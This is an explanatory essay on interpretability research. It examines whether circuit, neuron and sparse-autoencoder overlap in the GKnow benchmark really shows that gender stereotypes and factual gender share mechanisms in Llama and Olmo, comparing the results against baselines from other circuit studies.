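Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can find signals that researchers did not decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The goal is for each feature to correspond to a single concept. Individual neurons often don't, possibly because models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

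Tumurchuluun and colleagues used this technique to look for features linked to stereotypes. For ambiguous questions, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson had trouble using a phone, they compared each feature's activation on the stereotypical answer ("grandfather") with its activation on the other answer. They kept the three features whose activations differed most for each social category in each part of a layer. Llama-Scope, one set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, yielded 1,741 features, 139 of which had published descriptions.

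Of the 38 described features for gender, 14 concerned words for groups such as "Women" and "Men", 12 family roles such as "mother" and "father", and 8 pronouns. The search for stereotypes therefore mostly found features for factual gender. This result is consistent with stereotypes reusing the factual signal, but the method makes it likely even if they don't. If one answer to a gender question refers to a woman and the other to a man, features that distinguish women from men will stand out whether or not they are related to the stereotype.

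Switching the features off one at a time gave mixed results. With Llama-Scope, 62.5 percent of the measured effects were reductions in bias, but only 9.6 percent were statistically significant reductions. With another set of autoencoders trained on the same model, the average effect was close to zero. In Llama-Scope, 47 percent of the features aligned with some word in the vocabulary more closely than chance would predict, compared with 9 percent in the other set. A feature that seems to represent "stereotyped gender" or "factual gender" may therefore partly reflect the autoencoder's training.

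Tumurchuluun and colleagues did not test factual gender separately. A much more direct test of whether gender bias and factual gender share a signal would be to switch off the features for "mother" and "Women" and compare how much the model's preference for "she" changes after "sister" and after "nurse".

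## Could the way the tests are built produce the overlap?

GKnow's stereotyped and factual prompts have more in common than gender. "The nurse is nice, isn't" and "The sister is nice, isn't" differ by one noun, call for the same answer, and are paired with similar counterfactual prompts in the circuit search. Each similarity could create overlap even in a model that handled stereotyped and factual gender separately.

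The neuron and circuit results have different weaknesses. The neuron ranking measures only the probability of the expected word, so it can include neurons that promote pronouns in general. But it uses no counterfactual prompts, and all its lists are the same length. The circuit search relies on counterfactual prompts and produces circuits of different sizes, but it mostly excludes parts of the model that behave the same way on the original and counterfactual prompts. Sentences shared between the bias and knowledge tests could inflate the overlap in both results.

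### The same answer words

If most of the shared neurons simply promote pronouns, switching them off should make pronouns of every kind less likely. Veloso and Schütze ran a similar test on Olmo. They switched off the five highest-ranked neurons for predicting a pronoun after a stereotyped noun, then counted the parts of speech among the model's ten most likely next words. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

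The count includes both "she" and "he", so neurons that only shifted probability from one to the other would have left it almost unchanged. At least some of the five must therefore promote pronouns as a class. The rise in verbs suggests that these neurons may help Olmo recognise a tag question, though nobody has tested this. Of the 41 pronoun templates, 20 end in "doesn't" or "didn't", where a verb can also follow, as in "The nurse cooks very well, doesn't need". The count doesn't show whether the balance between "she" and "he" changed.

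In Llama, general pronoun neurons probably don't explain all of the overlap. A neuron that promotes pronouns after any cue should be on all four of the model's pronoun lists. The lists for "sister" and "Mary" share only 40 neurons, so at most 40 of the 70 neurons that "sister" and "nurse" share can be on all four. Some of the other 30 may still be general pronoun neurons that narrowly missed the top 100 for names. In Olmo, every two pronoun lists share at least 76 neurons, so general pronoun neurons could account for nearly all of the 84 neurons that "sister" and "nurse" share.

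This explanation is much weaker for circuits. A connection's score depends on how much the sending component's output changes between the original and the counterfactual prompt. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" both call for a subject pronoun, so a component that signals only that a subject pronoun should come next would have nearly the same output on both, and its connections would score close to zero.

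Researchers can test how much a one-sided score matters by comparing it with a two-sided one. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used both to search for biased connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The one-sided score was the total probability of the male words among the ten most likely next words, and the two-sided score was that total minus the total for female words. Ranking GKnow's neurons by each kind of score would show how many of the 70 depend on the one-sided score.

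### The same sentence

Circuits can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts such as "The book on the table", where the next verb has to agree with the subject, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups, even though the task was the same.

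*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by smaller differences in wording. One attention head in GPT-2 small took part in both clusters but received very different signals in each, so even a shared component may be processing different information.

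These findings make it hard to know what counts as a high overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average connection IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the model and task. Llama's "nurse" and "sister" circuits for pronouns are in the middle of this range, with an IoU of 0.46, although the two studies chose their connections differently. Two variants of one task in Qwen2.5-7B also had an IoU of 0.46, but one variant's circuit recovered only 39 percent of the model's performance on the other variant, whose own circuit recovered 93 percent.

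Wording seems to matter less in some larger models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters use to grade text. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Renaming the labels in the prompt changed the circuits more.

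If wording shapes the circuits and neuron lists in GKnow, "nurse" and "sister" may overlap partly because they appear in the same 41 templates. The benchmark can't test this properly, because names and gender words appear in those templates too, and the main difference is that names have no "The" before them, as in "Mary is nice, isn't". In Llama, "sister" shares far more neurons with "nurse" than with names or gender words such as "woman". Template wording alone can't explain these differences, because "The woman is nice, isn't" has the same form as "The sister is nice, isn't".

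The number of cues might explain these results. The two noun tasks have far more cues than the name and gender-word tasks, so the quirks of individual words largely cancel out in the noun tasks but less so in the others. A fair comparison would use the same number of cues for every task.

Veloso and Schütze found that a prompt's wording can change a model's answer. They considered prompts that offered a choice, such as "Usually, what gender (men or women) are doctors? They are typically". Olmo's most likely answer was "male", but it became "women" when they reversed the options. They decided not to use such prompts.

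### Changing the sentence and the answer together

Feldhus and colleagues also found that circuits depend on the form of the answer. They asked Gemma-3-12B to judge whether sentences were grammatical, either by rating them from 1 to 5 or by choosing a label. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, 3 were in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the labelling circuit. They conclude that the shared heads help make the judgment and the others turn it into a rating or a label.

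Gender could work similarly. A few parts of the model might represent the person's gender, while many others produce either a pronoun or a gender word. Two tasks with the same answer type would then overlap mostly in the parts that produce the answer. Comparing tasks with different answer types would be a better way to find the parts that represent gender.

GKnow's published matrices allow this comparison. The table pairs pronoun tasks with gender-word tasks, so neither the sentences nor the answers are the same.

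| Pronoun task against gender-word task | Both factual | Both stereotyped | Factual pronoun, stereotyped gender word | Stereotyped pronoun, factual gender word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, shared neurons | 11 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Olmo, shared neurons | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama, connection IoU | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Olmo, connection IoU | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Much of the original overlap disappears when the two words call for different kinds of answers. In Llama, "sister" and "nurse" share 70 neurons when both call for a pronoun, but only 9 or 12 when one calls for a pronoun and the other for a gender word.

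The remaining overlap, however, is about as large between a factual and a stereotyped task as between two factual tasks or two stereotyped ones. If Llama or Olmo had separate mechanisms for factual and stereotyped gender, and used each for both types of answer, the first two columns should contain higher numbers than the last two. The difference is almost zero for neurons and small for connections, where the averages are 0.125 and 0.115 in Llama, and 0.255 and 0.24 in Olmo. Each circuit counts once towards each average, so differences in circuit size should largely cancel out.

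This is some of the best evidence in GKnow against separate mechanisms, although Veloso and Schütze do not make the comparison themselves. It is still limited, because the lists cover only the top 100 neurons and the 9 to 22 that remain may have nothing to do with gender.

### The counterfactual prompt

The counterfactual prompts in GKnow introduce factual gender into the search for stereotype circuits. Hanna and colleagues replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". In GKnow, Veloso and Schütze did the same for stereotyped and factual nouns, using "male" and "woman" or another factually gendered noun with the right number of tokens. The search therefore compares "The nurse said that" with something like "The man said that".

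Every connection outside the circuit keeps its value from the counterfactual prompt, and those values push the model towards "he". A circuit for "nurse" therefore has to include the connections that carry the factual gender of "man", if only to stop them from carrying it. So it may contain much of the factual circuit even if the model never uses those connections to associate nurses with women.

A small invented model shows how large this effect could be. It has one connection for factual gender and another for stereotypes, and its preference for "she" over "he" is the sum of the values they carry. The factual connection carries 2 for "sister" and −2 for "man". The stereotype connection carries 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "mechanic". Each connection carries 0 for the other two words. The table gives the faithfulness of each possible circuit.

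| Connections in the circuit | "Sister", contrasted with "man" | "Nurse", contrasted with "man" | "Nurse", contrasted with "mechanic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| factual only | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| stereotype only | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.67 comes from a circuit that contains only the factual connection. On "nurse", that connection has a value of 0, and the stereotype connection keeps its value from "man", which is also 0. The model's preference is therefore 0. The counterfactual preference was −2, so the circuit's faithfulness is $(0+2)/(1+2) = 0.67$.

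With Veloso and Schütze's threshold of 0.8, the smallest circuit for "sister" would contain one connection and the smallest circuit for "nurse" would contain both, so their IoU would be 0.5. The stereotype circuit would recover all of the performance on facts, and the factual circuit would recover 0.67 on stereotypes. Llama's real pronoun circuits look similar. The noun circuits have an IoU of 0.46, the stereotype circuit recovers 0.87 to 0.97 on facts, and the factual circuits recover 0.55 to 0.75 on stereotypes. Completely separate connections could therefore produce the pattern that Veloso and Schütze interpret as severe entanglement. The invented model shows only that these results don't rule out Llama working this way.

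Real measurements suggest that the problem is serious. Hanna and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, the score of the stereotypical pronoun exceeded that of the other pronoun by 0.88 on average. On the counterfactual prompts, the difference was −3.22. A circuit with no preference at all would have a faithfulness of

$$\frac{0+3.22}{0.88+3.22}\approx 0.79$$

To reach 0.8, it would need a preference of only 0.06, about 7 percent of the original.

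The average probabilities on GKnow's test prompts also allow a rough estimate for Llama and Olmo. Preference here is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two gendered answers. The estimate requires assuming that the counterfactual prompts produce preferences as strong as the factual test prompts do. For Llama, the preference is about 0.85 on stereotypes and 2.55 on facts, so a circuit with no preference would score $2.55/(0.85+2.55) = 0.75$.

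| Model | Estimated score with no preference | Factual circuits on stereotypes, pronouns | Factual circuits on stereotypes, gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Olmo | 0.74 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.62–0.72 |

Only Olmo's pronoun circuits clearly exceed the estimate. In the other three cases, the factual circuits may reproduce none of the stereotype, even though they recover up to three quarters of the model's "performance" on stereotyped prompts (a faithfulness of 0.75). The estimates are uncertain, partly because the averages combine pronoun and gender-word prompts, but they show that a faithfulness this high is not good evidence that a factual circuit produces stereotypes.

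A neutral contrast would largely solve the problem. Chandna and colleagues replaced professions such as "doctor" with "broadcaster", because the models' predictions after this word were the most gender-neutral. A circuit with no preference would then score about zero. But the original and counterfactual prompts would differ less, so small errors would affect faithfulness more.

The tests could instead contrast "nurse" with "mechanic" and "sister" with "brother". In the invented model, the factual connection would then score 0 on "nurse" and the stereotype connection would score 1. If the model used a single connection for both kinds of gender, that connection would score 1 on both "nurse" and "sister". The contrast with "mechanic" can therefore distinguish separate connections from a shared one, which the contrast with "man" cannot do.

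### Circuit size and the 80 percent cut-off

A circuit's size affects both its IoU with other circuits and how much performance it recovers on other tasks. Size differences probably matter less for components than for connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that component overlap between tasks was fairly stable once circuits contained at least 5 percent of the candidate components.

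The 80 percent cut-off makes circuit sizes harder to compare because it can be much stricter for facts than for stereotypes. For facts, if "sister" and "man" produce equally strong preferences in opposite directions, a circuit with no preference scores 0.5, so a circuit needs 60 percent of the original preference to reach 0.8. For stereotypes in GPT-2 small, it needs only 7 percent. This is another reason to give every circuit the same number of connections.

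Even when two circuits are the same size, their overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits found for the same task would overlap. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and searched for a circuit with each. EAP-IG, the method used for GKnow, generally gave less stable circuits than their own variant, and at best equally stable ones. Veloso and Schütze had only about 400 training prompts for each of their larger tasks. An IoU of 0.46 between "nurse" and "sister" would be close to the maximum if two random halves of the "nurse" prompts produced circuits with an IoU of 0.5, but it would suggest a substantial difference if the halves had an IoU of 0.9.

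### A fairer test with "nurse" and "sister"

A better experiment would put both words in two sentences with different answers:

- "The nurse said that" and "The sister said that", where the model chooses between "she" and "he".
- "The nurse won, and everyone praised" and "The sister won, and everyone praised", where it chooses between "her" and "him".

A neuron that only promotes subject pronouns could matter for the first pair but not the second. The counterfactual prompts would replace "nurse" with "mechanic" and "sister" with "brother". Researchers would score each neuron or connection by its effect on the log ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities.

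To check whether the test design produces the overlap, researchers could repeat the comparison with equal numbers of stereotyped and factual nouns, keep the same number of neurons or connections for each task, and run every search on two separate halves of the prompts. It would also help to choose stereotyped and factual nouns that produce similarly strong preferences. In Llama, this should be easier with masculine words, since "he" is almost as likely after stereotyped cues as after factual ones.

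The table shows what different explanations predict. "High" means close to the overlap between two halves of the same task.

| Overlap between | Only the sentence and answer matter | Separate gender mechanisms | One gender mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sister" and "nurse", same sentence | high | low | high |
| "sister" in the two sentences | low | high | high |
| "sister" in one sentence, "nurse" in the other | low | low | high |

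GKnow's pronoun tasks provide something like the first comparison, and their overlap is high for neurons. Its comparisons between pronouns and gender words resemble the other two, and the overlap is low. This pattern fits the first explanation best, but pronouns and gender words differ so much that the model may produce them with mostly different parts. "She" and "her" are much more alike, so comparing them should make a shared gender mechanism easier to detect.

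The final step would be to check whether the shared parts carry information about gender. Feldhus and colleagues did something similar with their grading circuits. They recorded the activity of the shared parts while a model gave a text the top rating of 5, then inserted it into a prompt where the model would normally answer "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed at least 99 percent of the answers to the positive label on four of the five datasets. The model never answered "5", so the inserted activity seems to have transferred the positive judgment but not the answer format. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure changed at most 25 percent of the answers on any dataset.

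For gender, researchers could record the shared parts' activity on "The nurse said that" and insert it into "The broadcaster won, and everyone praised". If these parts carry gender, "her" should become more likely relative to "him". If they only promote subject pronouns, "she" should become more likely, even though it doesn't fit the sentence. If "her" did not become more likely, repeating the procedure with "sister" in place of "nurse" would help explain why. If activity from "sister" made "her" more likely but activity from "nurse" did not, the shared parts would carry factual gender but not the stereotype. If neither worked, the method might be at fault.

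## Would two unrelated tasks overlap as much?

Llama's circuits for predicting a pronoun after "nurse" and after "sister" have a component IoU of 0.66. Circuits for two unrelated tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, might overlap just as much, so an overlap figure means little without a baseline. That baseline is very different for components, connections and neurons.

### Why chance is too easy a baseline

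The simplest baseline is chance. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of a model's parts, their expected IoU is about

$$\frac{p}{2-p}$$

For circuits that each contain 2 percent of the connections, this is 0.01. Almost any two real circuits will beat it.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of this kind in a study of "us vs. them" bias, a model's tendency to continue prompts about "we" more positively than matching prompts about "they". In Llama-3 8B, the 300 most important connections for positivity towards the ingroup and the 300 most important for negativity towards the outgroup had 33 percent in common. Two random lists would share about 0.05 percent. But some connections may rank highly on almost any task, which would make two lists overlap far more than chance predicts. Circuits for unrelated tasks are a better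 baseline because they also contain these general-purpose connections.

### Nearly any two tasks share components

Li and Subramani provide this baseline in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They compared six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, identifying who received an object, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of science questions in the ARC benchmark. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

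For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG, the method used for GKnow, and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They repeated the process with a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently to better estimate a component's effect.

With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average component IoU of 0.56. To test whether the circuits differed in function, Li and Subramani set the components of each one to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Their "specificity gap" is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is off, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is off. If addition lost 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 40 without another task's, the gap would be 20. The average gap was 0.7 points with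 EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so switching off another task's circuit hurt a task about as much, on average, as switching off its own. Setting components to their average values instead of zero gave similar gaps.

For most tasks, switching off a circuit did much more damage than switching off a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. So these circuits matter, but they aren't specific to one task.

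Unrelated tasks overlap partly because there are so few components to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its circuits each have about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, so any two circuits must be almost the same. The true-or-false circuit and the circuit for working out who received an object were identical. The published circuit sizes imply an average IoU of about 0.8 in the two Gemma models and roughly 0.35 to 0.43 in the Llama and Qwen models.

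GKnow's component IoUs for stereotyped and factual nouns, 0.66 to 0.84, are somewhat above the average of 0.56 for unrelated tasks in Gemma and well within the range for those tasks. They are further above the Llama figure, so some of the excess may be real. But the two studies build circuits differently. Veloso and Schütze select connections, and a component presumably counts as part of the circuit if any of its connections is selected. A circuit with tens of thousands of connections could easily include most of Llama's 1,056 components. If two circuits each included a random 80 percent of them, the formula above gives an expected IoU of 0.67. The component overlap in GKnow is therefore very weak evidence that stereotypes and facts share anything specific to gender.

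Circuits can also differ more between search methods than between tasks. Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### Connections overlap much less

The baseline overlap is far lower for connections than for components. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for a set of tasks that included predicting stereotypical pronouns. Every pair of circuits had a component IoU of at least about 0.25, but their connection IoU was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Variants of the same task, such as naming a capital's country and a country's capital, reached about 0.6 for components and 0.4 for connections.

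*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) extended the comparison to larger models, including Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B, which are closely related to the two models in the GKnow experiments. The study tested whether tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, use different circuits from tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. One of the five formal tasks was predicting a pronoun from a factually gendered noun, as in "The heroine went home because".

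The median connection IoU was 0.11 between two tasks and only slightly higher, 0.15, between two formal tasks. The closest pair was again capitals and countries, at 0.43. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". When they removed the connections common to all tasks, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

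By this standard, GKnow's connection IoUs of 0.39 to 0.46 between the circuits for stereotyped nouns like "nurse" and factual nouns like "sister" are high, about the same as for two versions of one task. But Llama's two circuits for stereotyped nouns, one for pronouns and one for gender words, have an IoU of 0.11, the same as the median for two different tasks.

### Neurons overlap least

Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with individual neurons and found nearly the opposite. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did, or by 26.8 points more when they used RelP. The circuits for the two sets of science questions had an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair of circuits exceeded 0.19.

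Differences in size keep some of these IoUs low. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the harder science questions had about 170 neurons and the circuit for the colour questions about 6,900, so their IoU could not exceed 0.03 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. Size doesn't fully explain the low overlap, because the addition circuit had about 850 neurons but shared an average of only 25 with each of the other circuits. In GKnow, by comparison, stereotyped and factual nouns share 57 to 84 of their top 100 neurons.

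The table compares the IoUs. The last column gives the closest pair of related tasks. For components and neurons, that pair is the two sets of science questions, and for connections it is capitals and countries.

| Unit | Stereotyped and factual nouns in GKnow, same answer type | Different tasks | Closely related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.66–0.84 | 0.56 on average | 0.76–0.96 |
| Connections | 0.39–0.46 | 0.11 (median) | 0.43 |
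| Neurons | 0.40–0.72 | at most 0.19 | 0.35–0.56 |

The neuron overlap in GKnow is therefore far above what unrelated tasks produce. However, the unrelated tasks differ in their sentences and answers as well as their subject matter, whereas "nurse" and "sister" appear in the same sentences and lead to the same words. The methods also differ. Li and Subramani used contrasting prompts, but GKnow's neuron ranking doesn't use them, so it can include neurons that simply promote pronouns. The baseline shows that sharing 70 of the top 100 neurons isn't typical of just any two tasks, but it doesn't establish that the shared neurons represent gender.

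The overlap in GKnow falls to the baseline when the answer types differ. Pronoun tasks and gender-word tasks share 9 to 22 neurons, an IoU of about 0.05 to 0.12.

### Neurons that recur across prompts

Li and Subramani also found that the important neurons change from prompt to prompt, even within a task. The components in a task's circuit made up a median of 88.6 percent of an individual prompt's circuit, compared with 3.9 percent for neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders, which they tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

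One experiment with these features suggests that a list for a whole task may leave out the features that determine the answer. In the task about who received an object, 256 features were important on at least half of the prompts, but switching them off left accuracy at 100 percent. When the researchers instead switched off the top 10 percent of features for each prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ between prompts.

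The same could be true of GKnow. Neurons that respond to the template would matter after every noun and rank near the top of both lists. A neuron that links only "nurse" to women would matter for one noun in a hundred and probably appear on neither. The top neurons in GKnow can't all be template neurons, because switching off 50 of them changed the balance between the genders as well as the probability of neutral words. But a high overlap between two such lists is little evidence about neurons that handle individual words.

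### Superposition

Two tasks can also share a neuron because the model represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. It represents each feature as a pattern of activity over many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

For example, suppose that a model has to store three features in two neurons. It could use these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Strength of the feature | Strength with neuron 1 off |
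|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually female ("sister") | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stereotypically female ("nurse") | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Plural ("tables") | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |

A later layer calculates a feature's strength by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. On "sister", the total is 1 for the factual feature and −0.5 for the stereotype feature, so the stereotype feature's strength is set to zero. This method recovers each feature's strength exactly when only one feature is present. Two features that occur together interfere, but a model can still work well if this happens rarely.

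Switching off neuron 1 removes the factual feature and weakens the stereotype. A search would list neuron 1 for both "sister" and "nurse", even though the two features are separate in the model. The search would also list it for plurals.

Li and Subramani offer superposition as one reason different tasks share components. An MLP block in Llama has thousands of neurons, so it can easily contain separate features for gender and arithmetic. Superposition is a less convincing explanation for the neuron overlap in GKnow, because unrelated tasks are subject to it too and they share few neurons. If the model had placed the features for "nurse" and "sister" independently, there would be no reason for them to share so many more neurons.

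A model might still represent related features with similar patterns. A count of shared neurons can't show whether it represents "nurse" and "sister" as one feature or two similar ones, because that depends on directions.

### Running one task's circuit on another

Cross-task faithfulness also needs a baseline, and for unrelated tasks it is close to zero. In Hanna and colleagues' 2025 study, a circuit for one formal task recovered a median of 0.11 of the model's performance on another formal task. For two functional tasks, the median was 0.14. Between formal and functional tasks it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. GKnow's stereotype circuits recover 0.83 to 1.00 on factual tasks, which is clearly not something any circuit could do. (Part of the reason may be that the contrasting prompts contained words like "man".)

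*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) is a closer comparison because it used Llama-3.1-8B, one of GKnow's models. Its ten tasks included predicting the pronoun after a factually gendered noun, as in "The mother cried because" versus "The father cried because". Every circuit contained 2.5 percent of the model's connections, so differences in circuit size could not affect the overlap.

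The circuits for arithmetic and for rewriting arithmetic expressions recovered at most 0.05 of the pronoun task in any of the five models. The circuit for subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", recovered much more of the task in most of the models.

| Model | Agreement circuit on the pronoun task | Pronoun circuit on the agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.94 |
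| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07 | 0.30 |

With a score of 0.49 in Llama, the agreement circuit seems to carry about half of the difference between "she" and "he", which is just enough to cancel the preference for "he" from the contrasting prompt. The score does not mean that Llama gets about half of the pronouns right with this circuit, since a circuit with no preference between the two words would probably also score about 0.5.

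Even so, this is far more than for the arithmetic circuits. One plausible reason is that both tasks require the model to use a property of the subject, its number or its gender, later in the sentence. The model may also use this mechanism for both "nurse" (gender bias) and "sister" (factual gender).

A better baseline for GKnow would therefore keep the sentence but test grammatical number instead of gender. After "The sister said that" the model should prefer "she", and after "The sisters said that" it should prefer "they". Researchers could find the top 100 neurons behind this choice and compare them with the top 100 behind the choice between "she" and "he". If the two sets shared about 70 neurons, the overlap between "nurse" and "sister" would probably have little to do with gender. If they shared only 20, most of the overlap between "nurse" and "sister" would probably be related to gender.

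### How cross-task faithfulness can mislead

The 0.94 in the table is further from perfect than it looks, because the agreement circuit scores 1.60 on its own task in Llama. The pronoun circuit recovers only 59 percent of that. Kisako and colleagues warn that a score can also become very large when the original and contrasting prompts produce similar results, because the formula divides by the difference between them. They recommend checking the model's actual preferences before concluding that a circuit transfers.

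A circuit can also score well because it leaves out connections that work against the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that such a circuit may do well on another task even if it misses parts of the mechanism.

Circuit size also affects transfer between tasks. When Kisako and colleagues replaced their fixed-size circuits in Qwen3-8B with the smallest ones that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, transfer fell, especially from the circuits for spelling out arithmetic expressions. They suspect that the larger circuits had included connections that this task didn't need.

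Low overlap can also be misleading. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that a single connection, from the input to the first MLP block, was often crucial. Two circuits could share only that connection and a few others like it, yet still depend on the same computation. Their IoU would be low because it counts every connection equally.

Despite these problems, when two tasks have very high or very low overlap, their cross-task faithfulness is usually high or low too. Across task pairs in GPT-2 small, faithfulness correlated with component overlap at 0.86 and with connection overlap at 0.83. The two measures disagreed mostly on pairs with moderate overlap, and GKnow's connection IoUs are in that range.

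### Do bias circuits affect unrelated abilities?

If bias circuits consist largely of general-purpose parts, disabling them should damage abilities unrelated to bias. Prama and colleagues tested this in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two GPT-2 models. They took the 1 percent of connections most important for "us vs. them" bias and replaced the values these carried with values from a prompt that had a placeholder such as "abc" instead of the group's name. This reduced the bias score by 3 percent in GPT-2 small and 36 percent in Llama-3. Replacing the values of the same number of random connections reduced it by 2 and 10 percent, respectively.

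The models also became worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is "functionally entangled" with general language ability. But changing random connections damaged these abilities too. The targeted change would have to do more damage than the random one, preferably when both reduce the bias score by the same amount, to show that bias connections are especially important for language. Otherwise, the damage may simply come from overwriting thousands of connections.

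According to Prama and colleagues, Chandna and colleagues' search for biased connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2 also showed that gender and demographic bias overlap with components the models use for other tasks. Unrelated tasks share so much in Li and Subramani's results that we would expect to find such overlap for almost any behaviour.

If switching off a "bias" component in an ablation experiment makes a model less accurate about the gender of "sister", the component may be important for gender specifically or for the model's performance in general. Testing the model on an unrelated task, such as addition or subject–verb agreement, would help distinguish the two. If accuracy on "sister" fell much more than accuracy on agreement, the damage would be specific to gender.

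### Reuse may be real

General-purpose sharing is not necessarily an artefact. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn reusable operations during training, which may partly explain why they generalise to new tasks. On this view, two tasks that share a component do share a computation, though it is not unique to them.

In their case study of Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directed 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another directed much of its attention to task-relevant text: 34 percent to the digits in addition problems, 47 percent to the truth values in logic problems, and 47 percent to the names when the model had to work out who received an object.

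A head like this could also attend to "nurse" in one sentence and "sister" in another, and pass on what earlier layers had computed about each word. Both gender predictions would then depend on the head, and switching it off would damage both, even if the earlier layers had processed the stereotype and the fact in completely different ways.

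## Does a model treat a stereotype and a fact as different kinds of thing?

The earlier layers might process stereotypes and facts in the same way. A model could simply learn how strongly each word is associated with each gender, with "sister" near the feminine end of the scale and "nurse" closer to the middle. People would call one association a fact and the other a stereotype, but the model would represent only a difference in degree. Bias and knowledge could not be entangled in such a model, because they would be the same kind of association.

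In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) defends a similar view with three statements about nurses. The first is that a nurse is a healthcare worker, which is part of what the word means. The second is that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true at present. The third is that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is also true at present, but it would be wrong to guess that a woman at a party is a nurse because of her dress. Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for telling these statements apart, because it learns only from which words occur together, and "nurse" often occurs with both "hospital" and "she".

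This is a position paper without experiments. Its claim seems too strong, because phrases like "male nurse" give a model some evidence of the difference, but experiments are needed to show whether a model uses that evidence.

### What a single scale predicts

Suppose that each word has one number, its strength, which is positive for feminine words and negative for masculine ones, and that this number sets the model's preference for "she" over "he". Three things should follow:

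- The same parts of the model should matter for "sister" and "nurse", because both words set the same quantity.
- Stereotypes should produce weaker preferences than facts on average, but with no clear gap between the strongest stereotypes and the weakest facts.
- No neurons should be important for stereotypes alone.

The first and third predictions fit what Veloso and Schütze found, although other explanations fit too. Their stereotyped and factual neuron lists overlap heavily, and switching off Llama's "stereotype-only" neurons changed almost nothing. The average probabilities that Veloso and Schütze report for the expected answer allow a partial test of the second. These are the figures for Llama:

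| Cue | "She" | "He" | Feminine gender word | Masculine gender word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Factual noun | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Stereotyped noun | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

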